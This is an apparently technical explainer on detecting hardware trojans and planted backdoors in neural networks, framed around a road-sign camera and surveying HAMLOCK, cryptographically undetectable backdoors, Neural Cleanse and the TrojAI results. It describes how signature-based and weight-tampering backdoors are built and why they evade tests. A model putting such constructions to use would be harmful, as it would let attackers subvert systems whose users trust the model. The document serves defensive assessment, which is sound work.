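Both attacks need a dishonest participant in the supply chain. Warnecke and colleagues' attack also requires access to the finished device, for instance during a routine inspection or through a remote intrusion. They think states and multinational corporations could meet both requirements. Anyone with this much access to the camera could replace its model file instead. Checking the file's hash would reveal that change but not the trojan.

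HAMLOCK's abstract describes the trojan as undetectable. Amgain and colleagues judged logic tests and power measurements impractical and ran neither, so the claim is based on the circuits' small size. Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, was more hopeful in Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*. He said an effective defence could combine inspection of the finished silicon with monitoring of the network's internal behaviour while it runs.

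Warnecke and colleagues warn that monitoring the values inside a network adds so much work that it defeats the purpose of having an accelerator. A small camera with time to spare could perhaps handle the extra work, but a busy data centre probably couldn't.

Amgain and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks on deep-learning accelerators have not been widely observed. They cite a backdoor in a military-grade FPGA as evidence that attackers could carry them out, but that case is disputed.

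### The dispute over a military chip

The FPGA is the ProASIC3, a chip used in military and industrial equipment. In *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, Skorobogatov and Woods (2012) reported that they had extracted a secret key that activates a backdoor. They said the backdoor was in the silicon itself, not in firmware loaded onto the chip. According to Scientific American's *A Hacker-Ready Chip*, the backdoor allowed someone to reprogram supposedly secure memory and learn about the chip's internal logic.

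A draft became public by accident in May 2012. Skorobogatov recalls in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that it led to rumours about Chinese manufacturers putting backdoors into chips. The chip's maker, Microsemi, replied that there was "no designed feature that would enable the circumvention of the user security" (Evertiq, 2012). Microsemi also said it checks devices before shipping to make sure the facility is disabled, according to SecurityWeek.

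The blog Errata Security (2012) said the function was probably a debugging feature, and that a manufacturer was very unlikely to have added it. After Microsemi's reply, the blog suggested that both sides might be right, because the researchers could have broken into a higher level of access that customers didn't know existed.

Skorobogatov and Woods call the backdoor "deliberately inserted" in their published paper, but engineers also insert debugging features deliberately, so it may have been one of those. The case is good evidence that a chip can have a powerful way in that its buyers don't know about, but it isn't evidence that anyone sabotaged a chip's arithmetic.

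If the camera's accelerator were an FPGA, an attacker could still use a backdoor to load an altered circuit after delivery. The assessor should treat the file that defines the circuit like firmware and compare its hash with the approved version's hash.

### Looking inside the chip

Many methods for finding a trojan compare the suspect chip with one known to be clean. This can work if a foundry altered some of the chips and the assessor has a clean one. But if the chip's designer or the supplier of a licensed block inserted the trojan, every chip has it.

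An assessor can also have a laboratory take a chip apart. Technicians polish or etch away one layer at a time and photograph each with an electron microscope, and software reconstructs the netlist from the images. This destroys the chip and requires expensive equipment and rare skills. Someone then has to find a few malicious gates in an unfamiliar circuit. Warnecke and colleagues consider this infeasible in practice for anyone except perhaps states. A clean result also doesn't prove that the chip in the camera is clean, since that chip may come from another batch.

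Ordinary images of a chip can miss some trojans. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) discusses trojans that alter only the chemical treatment of the silicon and leave the wiring unchanged. Finding these may require good images of the contact layer, which cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer.

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) examines a related trick, in which the attacker swaps standard cells (the ready-made groups of transistors that designers build circuits from) for others that look similar under a microscope. The paper describes this as an immediate risk for anyone who relies on microscope images to check a chip. Sharper images might reduce the risk, but according to the paper, producing them for a whole chip would probably be costly.

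*Trojan Awakener* (2021) uses a laser to image the state of a chip's logic and so to find dormant trojans. This method also needs a specialised laboratory, so it makes more sense for a chip that will go into thousands of cameras than for a single device.

### Measuring power and timing

A trojan uses a little power even while inactive, and it may slow some signals down. An assessor can measure both effects without damaging the chip, but normal differences between chips can hide a small trojan. According to the 2015 paper on countermeasures, such measurements can typically detect a trojan only if it is at least about a ten-thousandth to a thousandth the size of the original design.

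By that standard, neither neural network trojan is clearly undetectable. The circuit that Warnecke and colleagues added is about 1/400 of the accelerator. HAMLOCK's one-neuron circuit is about 1/1,300 of the VGG-16 accelerator and 1/2,200 of the LeNet one. It is only 1/40,000 of the much larger ResNet-18 accelerator, where it would probably go undetected. These comparisons are rough and count only the accelerator. The trojan's share would be smaller on a chip that also contains a main processor and other circuits.

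Researchers are still working on better detectors. *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (2026) uses a neural network to analyse how a chip's power use changes over time. *ADVERSARIAL* (2026) looks for trojans in a graph of the circuit's logic gates, and is meant for large designs. To use a method like this, an assessor needs the netlist, which the chip maker may be unwilling to share.

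Some designers add circuits solely to detect trojans. The 2015 paper points out that a dishonest manufacturer can alter these circuits too, so that they don't respond.

### Testing and proving the circuit's design

Engineers usually test a chip design before manufacture by simulating it on many inputs. In Chen, Huang and colleagues' *Hardware Trojan Design and Detection with Formal Verification to Deep Neural Network*, seven days of random simulation didn't activate the trojans that the team had put into a digit-reading network. One of these could reduce accuracy from 99.64% to 6.32%. Another leaked the weights without changing the accuracy, so even a test that activated it wouldn't have revealed it through wrong answers.

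The team then used formal verification, in which a program either proves that a design obeys a stated rule or finds a case where it doesn't. Their rules restricted the paths that data could take. One required the circuit's convolution unit to receive its pixels and weights only from the memory that stores them. Another forbade the weights from reaching the chip's output without passing through the convolution unit. The program found every trojan, in 0.3 seconds on average, because it analysed the circuit's connections and didn't need the trojans to be triggered.

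The speed is impressive, but the team wrote the rules for trojans it had designed itself. A similar rule would probably catch the weight-replacing trojan too, because its weights come from an extra store inside the accelerator. HAMLOCK changes a score that the correct circuit has computed, so catching it would take another rule, such as one requiring the final scores to depend only on the sums in the last layer. The assessor has to think of the right rule before the program can check it.

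This check also requires the source code of the design. The maker of a small camera usually buys its accelerator as a finished chip and may never see that code. Even if the rule holds for the source code, someone could have changed the design later, in the netlist or at the factory. If the maker can choose its supplier, it can ask for a design whose source is public, as Warnecke and colleagues suggest, but it still has to trust the factory.

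### Running the same pictures on two chips

The camera's maker can run the finished 8-bit network on a second chip from an independent manufacturer, such as an ordinary microcontroller. Because the network uses integer arithmetic, the two chips will produce identical scores if both compute correctly and follow the same rounding rules. This check is much cheaper than taking a chip apart, and it needs no design files.

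Suppose the accelerator contains a version of HAMLOCK adapted to integers, and the assessor runs a million ordinary pictures on both chips. All the scores will match, because the trojan does not change the arithmetic until the trigger appears. Like the earlier comparison between the reference model and the finished camera, this test gives no information about pictures with the yellow square.

A counter can hide a trojan in the same way. If the counter takes four years to reach its limit and trigger the trojan, comparing two chips' outputs for a month will not reveal it.

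The comparison is more useful if the camera contains both chips and keeps comparing their answers while in service. When a stop sign with the yellow square appears, the accelerator reports a speed limit and the microcontroller reports a stop sign. The camera can then act on neither answer and save the picture, which contains the trigger, for investigators.

The microcontroller needs to check only some of the accelerator's results. If each of the 1.7 million multiplications takes ten clock cycles, including the time to fetch the numbers, a 100 MHz microcontroller needs 0.17 seconds per picture and can check about one in five. An attack that lasted a second would affect 30 pictures, and the microcontroller would check about six of them. The camera should choose which pictures to check at random, so that a trojan can't act only on the unchecked ones.

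The two chips must be independent, and buying different brands does not guarantee this. The chips may contain the same licensed block, or the company may have used the same malicious compiler for both. Both chips also run the same weights, so an ordinary backdoor in the network gives the same wrong answer on each, and comparing their outputs does not reveal it.

A disagreement between the two chips doesn't show which one is wrong, so the camera has to stop reporting the sign. An attacker who knows the trigger can therefore still use a sticker to prevent the camera from reporting the sign. A third chip would allow a majority vote, at extra cost.

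## Testing behaviour, and what a passed test shows

Two chips can give the same wrong answer, so the assessor also has to check whether their answers are correct. The obvious way is to show the camera many signs that a person has already identified and count the mistakes.

### What 10,000 correct answers establish

Suppose the assessor draws 10,000 pictures independently from the kind the camera will see in service, and the camera makes no serious mistake, such as reporting a speed limit for a stop sign. Let p be the true share of such pictures on which it makes one. The camera passes a single picture with probability 1 − p, so it passes n independent pictures with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still plausible, the assessor sets this probability to 5%:

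(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. For 10,000 pictures the limit is 0.0003, or 0.03%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The limit has 95% confidence, meaning that a camera with a failure rate above 0.03% would pass the test less than one time in 20. One serious mistake among the 10,000 pictures would raise the limit to about 0.047%.

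The camera processes 30 pictures a second, or 2.6 million a day, so a 0.03% rate of serious mistakes, which the test is consistent with, would mean about 780 a day. The camera's software can remove many of them by waiting until the network gives the same answer for several pictures in a row, provided the mistakes don't come in runs.

The rule also requires independent pictures. Ten seconds of video of one stop sign contains 300 pictures, but they are so alike that they count as little more than one. The limit applies only to the conditions the assessor sampled, so pictures taken in summer provide little evidence about how the network handles signs covered in snow.

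Few networks would pass if the test counted every misread sign. The clean quantised network in Warnecke and colleagues' study would misread about 550 signs in 10,000. The rule is more useful for rare, serious failures, or for comparing two versions of the same network.

### Pictures that an attacker chooses

Let q be the share of test pictures that contain a backdoor's trigger. If the camera fails on a share a of the pictures without the trigger and a share b of those with it, its overall failure rate is

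p = (1 − q) · a + q · b

Stop signs with a small yellow square hardly ever occur by chance, so the error rate in a test is practically the same as the error rate on signs without the square, even if the network misreads every sign that has one. The test therefore doesn't show how often the network fails when an attacker puts such a sticker on a sign. Even if one picture in a million happened to contain the square, a test of 10,000 pictures would include one only about 1% of the time, and the resulting mistake would look like any other.

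For their 2017 paper BadNets, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg poisoned training pictures with small visible patches. One of their networks read American street signs well but mistook a stop sign with a sticker on it for a speed-limit sign. Its owner could have tested it on new pictures without the sticker and noticed nothing wrong.

The same problem arises outside image recognition. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a network for approving loans. The bank checks the network on past applications and finds it accurate. The company then sells a service that tells applicants how to change a few digits of the amount they request so that the network always approves the loan.

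### Searching for the trigger

Testing every picture the camera can record would find any trigger, but there are 256^3,072 possible pictures, or about 10^7,398. A computer testing a billion pictures a second since the Big Bang would have tested only about 4 × 10^26.

Testing with random pictures is hardly better. Suppose the trigger is a yellow square of 3 × 3 pixels, and each of its 27 colour values can lie anywhere in a range of 32 of the 256 possible levels. A patch of random noise matches it with a probability of (1/8)^27, or 1 in 2^81. Even with 900 possible positions for the patch, a computer testing a billion random pictures a second would need about 85,000 years on average to find the trigger.

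The search becomes practical if the assessor guesses what sort of trigger to look for. There are 57,600 ways to place a 3 × 3 square of a single colour on a picture (64 colours × 900 positions). The camera can process that many pictures in 32 minutes. Repeating this for one picture of each of the 22 signs takes about 12 hours and would probably find the yellow square. The search would miss a striped square or a faint pattern spread over the whole picture.

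Some engineers measure neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test picture has activated. A neuron that never activates during the test is worth inspecting, because a backdoor may be using it. But networks without a backdoor also contain neurons that never activate, and a backdoor may need only an unusual combination of ordinary neurons. The camera's last layer receives 2,048 features. A modest set of pictures could switch each of them on at least once, but it could not cover all 2^2,048 combinations of on and off, which is about 10^616. Coverage would also miss the altered neurons in HAMLOCK, which are active on ordinary pictures and reach higher values when the trigger appears.

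Adversarial search uses the weights to calculate which small pixel changes would raise the score for "speed limit", makes those changes, and repeats the calculation. This works when the trigger's effect builds up gradually. If a pale yellow patch raises the score a little and a brighter one raises it more, the search can follow the improvement to the full trigger. It fails when the backdoor requires an exact match, as ImpNet's does, because getting 299 of 300 values right has no more effect than getting none right.

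When the search finds a picture that fools the camera, the assessor still has to work out whether somebody planted the weakness. Many networks that nobody has tampered with also have adversarial examples, which are pictures that the network misreads after a small, carefully chosen change. A pattern that fools the camera on every stop sign is a problem for the road authority whether or not somebody planted it.

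### Testing the finished camera as well

The assessor should run these searches on the reference model, where the weights are available and a fast computer can test thousands of pictures a second. But some of the backdoors described earlier appear only after quantisation or compilation, and HAMLOCK's appears only on the altered chip. The assessor therefore also has to show the suspicious patterns to the finished camera, including those that had no effect on the reference model.

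Putting test pictures directly into the camera's memory is quick, but it bypasses the lens and the image sensor. The assessor should also hold some printed signs in front of the camera, at several distances and in different light. It helps to record all 22 scores, because a pattern that resembles the trigger may raise the "speed limit" score from 2.3 to 6 without changing which sign the network names.

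### What it means for a backdoor to be undetectable

A better search can find more triggers, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors have triggers no practical search can find, if certain problems in cryptography are as hard as most experts believe.

Their definition of a backdoor requires more than a trigger like the yellow square. The dishonest trainer produces a network together with a secret key. Anyone with the key can slightly change almost any input to make the network give the wrong answer.

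A backdoor is "undetectable" if no efficient method can distinguish a backdoored network from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. In this definition, an examiner is given one of the two networks, chosen by coin toss, and has to say which it is. A method is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

The definition has two main versions, which differ in what the examiner can see. With black-box undetectability, the examiner can choose inputs and observe outputs, as in all the tests on the camera so far. With white-box undetectability, the examiner also has every weight and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that the white-box guarantee is strictly stronger, because an examiner who has the weights can still run every black-box test.

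### A signature hidden in the picture

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simple backdoor based on a checksum. In a version adapted to the camera, the attacker divides the 3,072 colour values into 128 groups of 24 and chooses a secret 128-bit string. Each bit specifies whether the sum of one group must be odd or even. If all 128 sums match the string, the backdoor overrides the network and outputs the attacker's answer.

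A random picture has a 1 in 2^128 chance of passing this check. The attacker can make any picture pass by changing one value by a single level in each group that is wrong. This takes about 64 changes on average, and they are too small for anyone to see. But anyone who reads the network's weights or collects enough altered pictures can recover the secret string.

The full construction replaces the checksum with a digital signature, the same tool that protects firmware updates. The attacker keeps a private signing key and builds the matching public key into the network. The network checks whether one part of each input is a valid signature of another part. If it is, the network gives whatever answer the attacker encoded in the input. Otherwise it gives the original network's answer.

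The original and altered networks can therefore disagree only on an input that contains a valid signature. To find such an input without the private key, an examiner would have to forge a signature, which signature schemes are designed to make infeasible even for someone who has seen many valid ones. Testing ten trillion pictures would be no better than testing 10,000. The method can backdoor any network, and the proof needs only the assumption that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them.

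An examiner who has the weights can't forge a signature either, but might notice that the network contains a signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build the check as a four-layer network that looks fairly natural, but they don't prove that it escapes white-box inspection.

This attack is poorly suited to the road-sign camera. A signature has to be exact to the last bit, and an attacker with a sticker can't control the lowest bit of each pixel after the light passes through a lens and a noisy sensor. Someone who controls the sensor's firmware could, but they could also just send the network a false picture. The attack suits a service that accepts files from strangers, such as the bank's loan system.

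### Backdoors hidden from someone who reads the weights

The white-box results cover two special kinds of network. In both, the first layer has random weights that training never changes.

The first kind uses random Fourier features. Each feature is a cosine, cos(2π(g·x + b)), where x is the input, g is a list of random weights, b is a random number and g·x is the sum of each weight times its matching input value. Training sets only the last layer, which combines the cosines into a yes-or-no answer.

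The attacker draws the weights g from a slightly different distribution, in which g·s is always very close to a whole number plus one half for a secret vector s. Adding s to the input then changes the sign of every cosine. For example, if g·x + b is 0.1, the feature is cos(0.2π), or 0.81. If g·s is 3.5, adding s gives cos(7.2π), or −0.81. Since every feature changes sign, the total does too, and this reverses the answer.

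Telling these weights apart from ordinary random ones would require solving certain lattice problems, such as estimating the shortest distance between two points in a regular grid with hundreds of dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers, and several new encryption standards depend on that belief.

The trainer tampers only with the random numbers, so the network could contain the backdoor even if the customer had mathematical proof that the trainer ran the agreed program on the agreed data. But this backdoor has a weakness that the signature version lacks, because anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to obtain s, and then use the backdoor on other inputs.

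The other white-box result concerns random ReLU networks, which apply the ReLU to many random sums, average the results and compare the average with a threshold. The attacker makes the weights vary slightly more than usual along a secret direction that involves only a few of the inputs. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the average for an ordinary input is 0.40. Adding a large enough multiple of the secret direction to that input might raise the average to 0.89 with ordinary weights but to 1.20 with the attacker's weights, so only the backdoored network changes its answer.

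The proof assumes that the planted clique problem is hard, meaning that no efficient program can find a small, fully connected group of points hidden in a large random network. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the guarantee is weaker than cryptographers usually require, because an examiner's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero as the network grows, but may shrink slowly. The construction's stated conditions also require the change to the input to be larger overall than the input itself, although it affects only a few values. Goldwasser and colleagues present the construction as an illustration and did not try to optimise it.

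### What the theorems leave open

The theorems show that a dishonest trainer could build such backdoors, but they give no reason to think that ordinary trained networks contain them. Many simpler backdoors, including BadNets-style ones, leave traces that a scanner can often find.

The white-box proofs also don't cover the camera's network, because training adjusts all of its layers. The black-box result does cover it, so the 2022 paper proves that testing the camera's behaviour can't rule out every backdoor. The paper leaves open whether someone could do so by reading the weights.

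All the proofs describe what happens as networks grow, so they don't give the number of years an examiner would need for a network with 50,000 weights. They also depend on assumptions that nobody has proved, though an efficient method of breaking the lattice assumption would endanger much more than neural networks.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, raise a different objection to the random Fourier result. They report, crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, that someone without the secret key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the key provides. The backdoor may therefore give its owner no special power, even if it is perfectly hidden.

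### Later constructions

Researchers have since tried to extend white-box undetectability to more realistic networks. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi (2024) use indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that are the same size and always give the same answers. They argue that a company might legitimately scramble a network before releasing it, to protect its secrets. A backdoor in the scrambled network is undetectable even to someone with the weights and architecture. They also extend the idea to language models.

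The method is far too slow for practical use. Bogdanov and colleagues add that it hides a backdoored network only among honest networks that also contain scrambled circuits. An assessor can therefore avoid the problem by refusing networks that contain scrambled circuits, which a camera that reads road signs does not need.

Even an examiner with unlimited computing power could do only slightly better than guessing whether a network contains Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor. An attacker with the secret key can change an input substantially while the network's output stays almost the same, which is the opposite of the yellow square's effect. The attacker could therefore pass off one thing as another. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find such a pair of inputs.

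The result applies to deep networks that meet three conditions, and the camera's network meets only the first. The inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, as the camera's pixels are. The first layer must be fixed and random, and must greatly reduce the number of values, but the camera's first layer is a trained convolution. The remaining layers must never turn clearly different values into nearly equal ones, but the camera's ReLU turns both −1 and −2 into 0.

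Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, claim to prove that a backdoor can be hidden in ordinary pre-trained image networks, including convolutional ones. Their attack adds random noise and a small amount of a secret direction to groups of weights in the fully connected layers at the end of the network. They prove that telling the backdoored network from one with only the noise added is as hard as a known statistical problem, closely related to the one behind the random ReLU result.

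They tested the attack on pictures of German traffic signs, among others. The table gives their average results. The last column shows how much of the backdoor remained after a defender retrained the altered layers with 20 passes over about 390 clean pictures.

| Network | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, noise only | Accuracy, backdoored | Attack success | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
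| ConvNet | 88.7% | 88.6% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 4.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| Vision Transformer | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.2% |

These results fit badly with the claim of undetectability. According to the proof, no efficient test should distinguish the backdoored network from the noise-only one, but ResNet-18's accuracy differs by seven percentage points between the two, a gap an examiner could often detect with a thousand ordinary signs. The proof describes very wide layers, so it may have little bearing on layers of this size. An assessor who doesn't know how accurate the network should be could still miss the loss. The Vision Transformer, a newer type of image network, lost only 0.4 points.

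Eggen and colleagues object to the comparison with a noise-only network because ordinary training doesn't produce one. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter because the noise-only network gives almost the same answers as the original. A fair detector must therefore accept it, and must then accept the backdoored network too. The argument is sound for detectors, but an assessor doesn't have to accept every harmless network. If the supplier can't explain why someone added noise to the weights, the assessor can ask for the network without the noise.

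Eggen and colleagues' attack strengthens a direction the network already uses to separate two classes. They report high success rates and almost no loss of accuracy on ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer. They conjecture, without proof, that nobody can detect the change in practice. White-box undetectability remains plausible but unproven for modern networks trained in the ordinary way.

### Removing a backdoor that nobody has found

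An owner might remove a backdoor without detecting it, just as washing one's hands removes germs without anyone seeing them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison and credits it to Or Zamir.

Their method is based on an old way of correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits) but gives wrong answers for 15% of all pairs, scattered at random. To add 27 and 58, the user picks a random number, say 40, and asks the program for 27 + 40 (67), then 58 − 40 (18), and finally 67 + 18 (85). Each of the three calls is wrong at most 15% of the time, so the result is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the user doesn't know which pairs the program gets wrong.

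The same trick can work on a trained model if the correct answers have a simple structure. Suppose the correct answer is always 3 times one input plus 2 times another, and an attacker has corrupted the model's answer for the inputs 4 and 5. The owner adds random amounts, say 7 and 1, and runs the model on the sums, 11 and 6, which gives 45. Running it on 7 and 1 gives 23. The difference is 22, the correct answer for 4 and 5, although the owner never ran the model on that pair.

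Goldwasser and colleagues choose the random questions so that each one, taken alone, looks like an ordinary input. The attacker can't corrupt the model's answers to many ordinary inputs without making it fail a normal accuracy test. The method therefore uses good average accuracy to protect the particular input that the attacker chose.

The method needs only black-box access and assumes nothing about the model beyond what the owner can check, but it assumes a lot about the task. The correct answers must be close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function of yes-or-no inputs. Fourier-heavy functions include those that depend on only a few inputs and those that a short series of yes-or-no questions can compute. For Fourier-heavy functions, the method produces a whole clean model. For linear functions and polynomials, it corrects one answer at a time, which takes less work.

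Nobody has shown that reading road signs is a task of this kind. There is no known way to work out what one picture shows by combining a network's answers to other, randomly chosen pictures. The 2024 paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models in future.

An easier defence is to average the camera's answers over many slightly noisy copies of a picture. The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues analyses a defence of this type. It works if the noise is larger than the attacker's change to the picture. Slight noise doesn't hide a yellow square on a stop sign, so averaging the answers doesn't remove the square's effect. Too much noise makes the network useless, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare for it.

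Retraining on clean pictures works unevenly against backdoors, as the traffic-sign results show. With photographs of ten kinds of object, the ConvNet's backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time after retraining. A malicious supplier can also prepare a network to resist retraining. Goldwasser and colleagues describe combining three copies of a network by majority vote. Changing any single weight then never changes the answer, so no such change improves the network, and standard retraining leaves every weight as it was. An assessor who looks at the architecture should notice the three copies.

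If the company needs a supplier only for its computers, it can provide the training program, the data and the random numbers itself, and require proof that the supplier used them. Such proofs currently take far more computation than the training itself. The company could instead train a network of 50,000 weights on its own computer, probably within a day. It would still need training pictures that nobody has tampered with.

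## Inspecting the weights for backdoors

A company that buys a trained network usually gets its weights, so an assessor can inspect them for a backdoor as well as test the network's answers. The two main methods are weight analysis, which looks for unusual statistics in the weights and doesn't require running the network, and trigger inversion, which runs the network to try to reconstruct the input pattern that activates a backdoor. Neither can find a backdoor that a compiler or an altered chip adds later, and the undetectability theorems suggest that a skilled attacker could hide some backdoors from both.

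### Learning what a backdoored network looks like

Weight analysis starts with a collection of many networks, some clean and some with known backdoors. A program computes statistics for each one, such as the smallest, largest and average weight in every layer, and how widely the weights vary. An ordinary classifier, such as a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), then learns which statistics are typical of backdoors. To scan a new network, the program computes the same statistics and the classifier estimates the probability that the network has a backdoor.

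The order of the neurons complicates this. The camera's first layer has 16 filters. Swapping two of them, along with the weights that receive their outputs, changes the file but not the camera's answers, so the same network can be stored with these filters in any of about 21 trillion orders. A classifier that compares the 500th weight of one network with the 500th of another may therefore be comparing unrelated weights.

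One solution is to sort the weights first. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, includes tests of this method. For networks trained from scratch, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on small networks that read handwritten digits, and from 0.44 to 0.90 on networks that read German traffic signs. (An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.) But sorting made the results worse for several networks adapted from existing ones, probably because their neurons were already in matching order.

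A TrojAI team at the University of California San Diego used a simpler test that works on a single network. If a trigger works on pictures of every class, the last layer has to assign a much wider range of features to the attacker's class than to any other. Features are never negative after a ReLU, so training tends to do this by giving that class unusually large positive weights. The test adds up the weights for each class and checks whether one total stands out.

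The camera has 22 such totals, each the sum of 2,048 weights. Suppose "speed limit" has a total of 9 and the others range from −2.5 to 2.5. Dixon's Q-test divides the gap between the highest total and the next by the whole range, which gives (9 − 2.5) / (9 + 2.5) = 0.57. If the total for "speed limit" were 3, the result would be 0.09. Quantisation typically changes each total by about 0.07, so the assessor can also run this test on the camera's 8-bit file.

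The totals vary naturally between designs, so it is hard to choose a threshold without other networks to compare. A backdoor that affects only stop signs may not produce a high total. An attacker who knows about the test could probably hide a high total by making some of the other weights for that class more negative.

### Working backwards to the trigger

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, as the first method to reconstruct triggers. The method assumes that a backdoor makes it easier to get pictures classified as the attacker's chosen class. Getting the network to classify any picture as a "speed limit" sign should normally require changing a lot of the picture, but if there is a backdoor for that class, changing a few pixels is enough.

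For each class t, the program searches for a mask m and a pattern d. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, where 0 leaves the pixel alone and 1 replaces it with the pattern. A picture x becomes

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · d

and the program looks for the m and d that minimise

average of L(f(x′), t) + λ · (sum of the values in m)

The average is over a set of clean pictures. L is the classification loss, which is low when the network f confidently assigns the altered picture to class t. The second term penalises large masks, and λ sets how heavily. The method minimises the sum of the two terms in small steps, as in the adversarial search described earlier.

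*Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which presents a backdoor that activates when a customer fine-tunes an image network, gives typical settings for Neural Cleanse. Its version runs for up to 300 steps per class, with λ set to 0.02 and a small extra penalty for ragged masks, and stops early if the network's average confidence in the chosen class reaches 99%. Searching all 22 classes of a network as small as the camera's would probably take minutes on a laptop.

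The program then checks whether one class needs a much smaller mask than the others. Suppose the median mask for the camera covers 60 pixels, and half of the masks are within 10 pixels of that. If "speed limit" needs only 9 pixels, its anomaly index is

(60 − 9) / (1.4826 × 10) = 3.4

The constant 1.4826 puts the index on roughly the same scale as standard deviations. Neural Cleanse treats an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor. A class that needed 40 pixels would have an index of 1.3 and pass.

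Unlike weight analysis, this search produces a pattern that the assessor can print and hold in front of the camera. If the camera then reports a speed limit for every sign, the maker can't dismiss the result as a statistical oddity.

The search can miss a backdoor that doesn't fit its assumptions. According to the 2021 overview, Neural Cleanse is based on the assumption that the trigger is small and works on pictures of any class. If a backdoor works only on stop signs, the assessor has to search every pair of classes separately, which takes 22 × 21 = 462 searches for 22 classes. The method also becomes less effective as triggers get larger, according to *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020).

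Several backdoors in one network can hide each other, because no single mask stands out if several are small. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports an attack of this kind that scored 1.65, so Neural Cleanse classified the network as clean. TrojAI researchers also developed GRASP, an attack that changes how the network responds near the trigger so that searches of this type miss it.

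False alarms are common too. *Pick your Poison* (2023) found that Neural Cleanse could produce nearly perfect triggers for classes that nobody had poisoned. In one case, the "trigger" for the class "airplane" looked like an airplane, so the network classified it correctly. The search can also get stuck before it finds a real trigger. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* warns that the settings need careful tuning for each network and even for each shape of trigger, which an assessor doesn't know in advance.

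### How TrojAI tested the detectors

Researchers often test a scanner on backdoors they have made themselves, which can make it seem better than it is. The TrojAI programme, which started in 2020, was set up to avoid this. NIST and its partners produced 19,264 networks for it, about half of them with backdoors. In each round of the programme, they published some labelled networks for the research teams to learn from and kept the rest secret. The teams submitted their detectors as finished programs, which NIST ran on its own computers without an internet connection.

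At first, NIST scored the detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises a confident wrong answer. A detector that always answered 50% would score 0.69, and the early target was half of that. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, so the programme switched to AUC. But AUC measures only how well a detector ranks networks. A buyer with one network needs a threshold for deciding whether its score is too high, and a good AUC doesn't provide one.

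The table gives the results that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion on image networks. The last two rounds used object detectors, which also have to locate objects in an image.

| Round | Secret test networks | AUC of each team |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 100 | Purdue 0.91 |
| August 2020 | 144 | Purdue 0.91, SRI 0.88, Indiana 0.71 |
| December 2020 | 288 | Purdue 0.92, SRI 0.91, Indiana 0.65 |
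| February 2021 | 288 | SRI 0.93, Purdue 0.90, Indiana 0.61 |
| September 2022 | 216 | SRI 0.86 |
| August 2022, object detection | 144 | Purdue 0.96 |
| February 2023, object detection | 185 | Purdue 0.93 |

Weight analysis worked much better in some rounds than in others. A simple linear classifier of the weights reached an AUC of 0.96 on the August 2022 networks and 0.99 on the September 2022 networks. On the February 2023 networks, its AUC was only 0.51 to 0.56, while another team's weight statistics reached 0.75. The August 2022 round had used two network designs and one set of pictures, which suits a classifier trained on examples. The February 2023 round was more varied.

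Weight analysis is usually faster than trigger inversion. In six of seven rounds, one team's program scanned all the networks in less than an hour, though the February 2023 round took 34 hours. Older trigger inversion scanners needed 50 hours on average for one object detector, when the limit was ten minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN reduced this to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising classes and positions.

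In the September 2022 round, stickers were harder to detect than filters that changed the colours of the whole picture. Detectors were more than 20% less accurate on backdoored networks without such filters. They were right 76% of the time for networks with fewer than 15 classes and 87% of the time for the rest. The camera has 22 classes, which should make a backdoor easier to detect, but an attacker would probably use a sticker, which would make it harder.

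### Where the detectors failed

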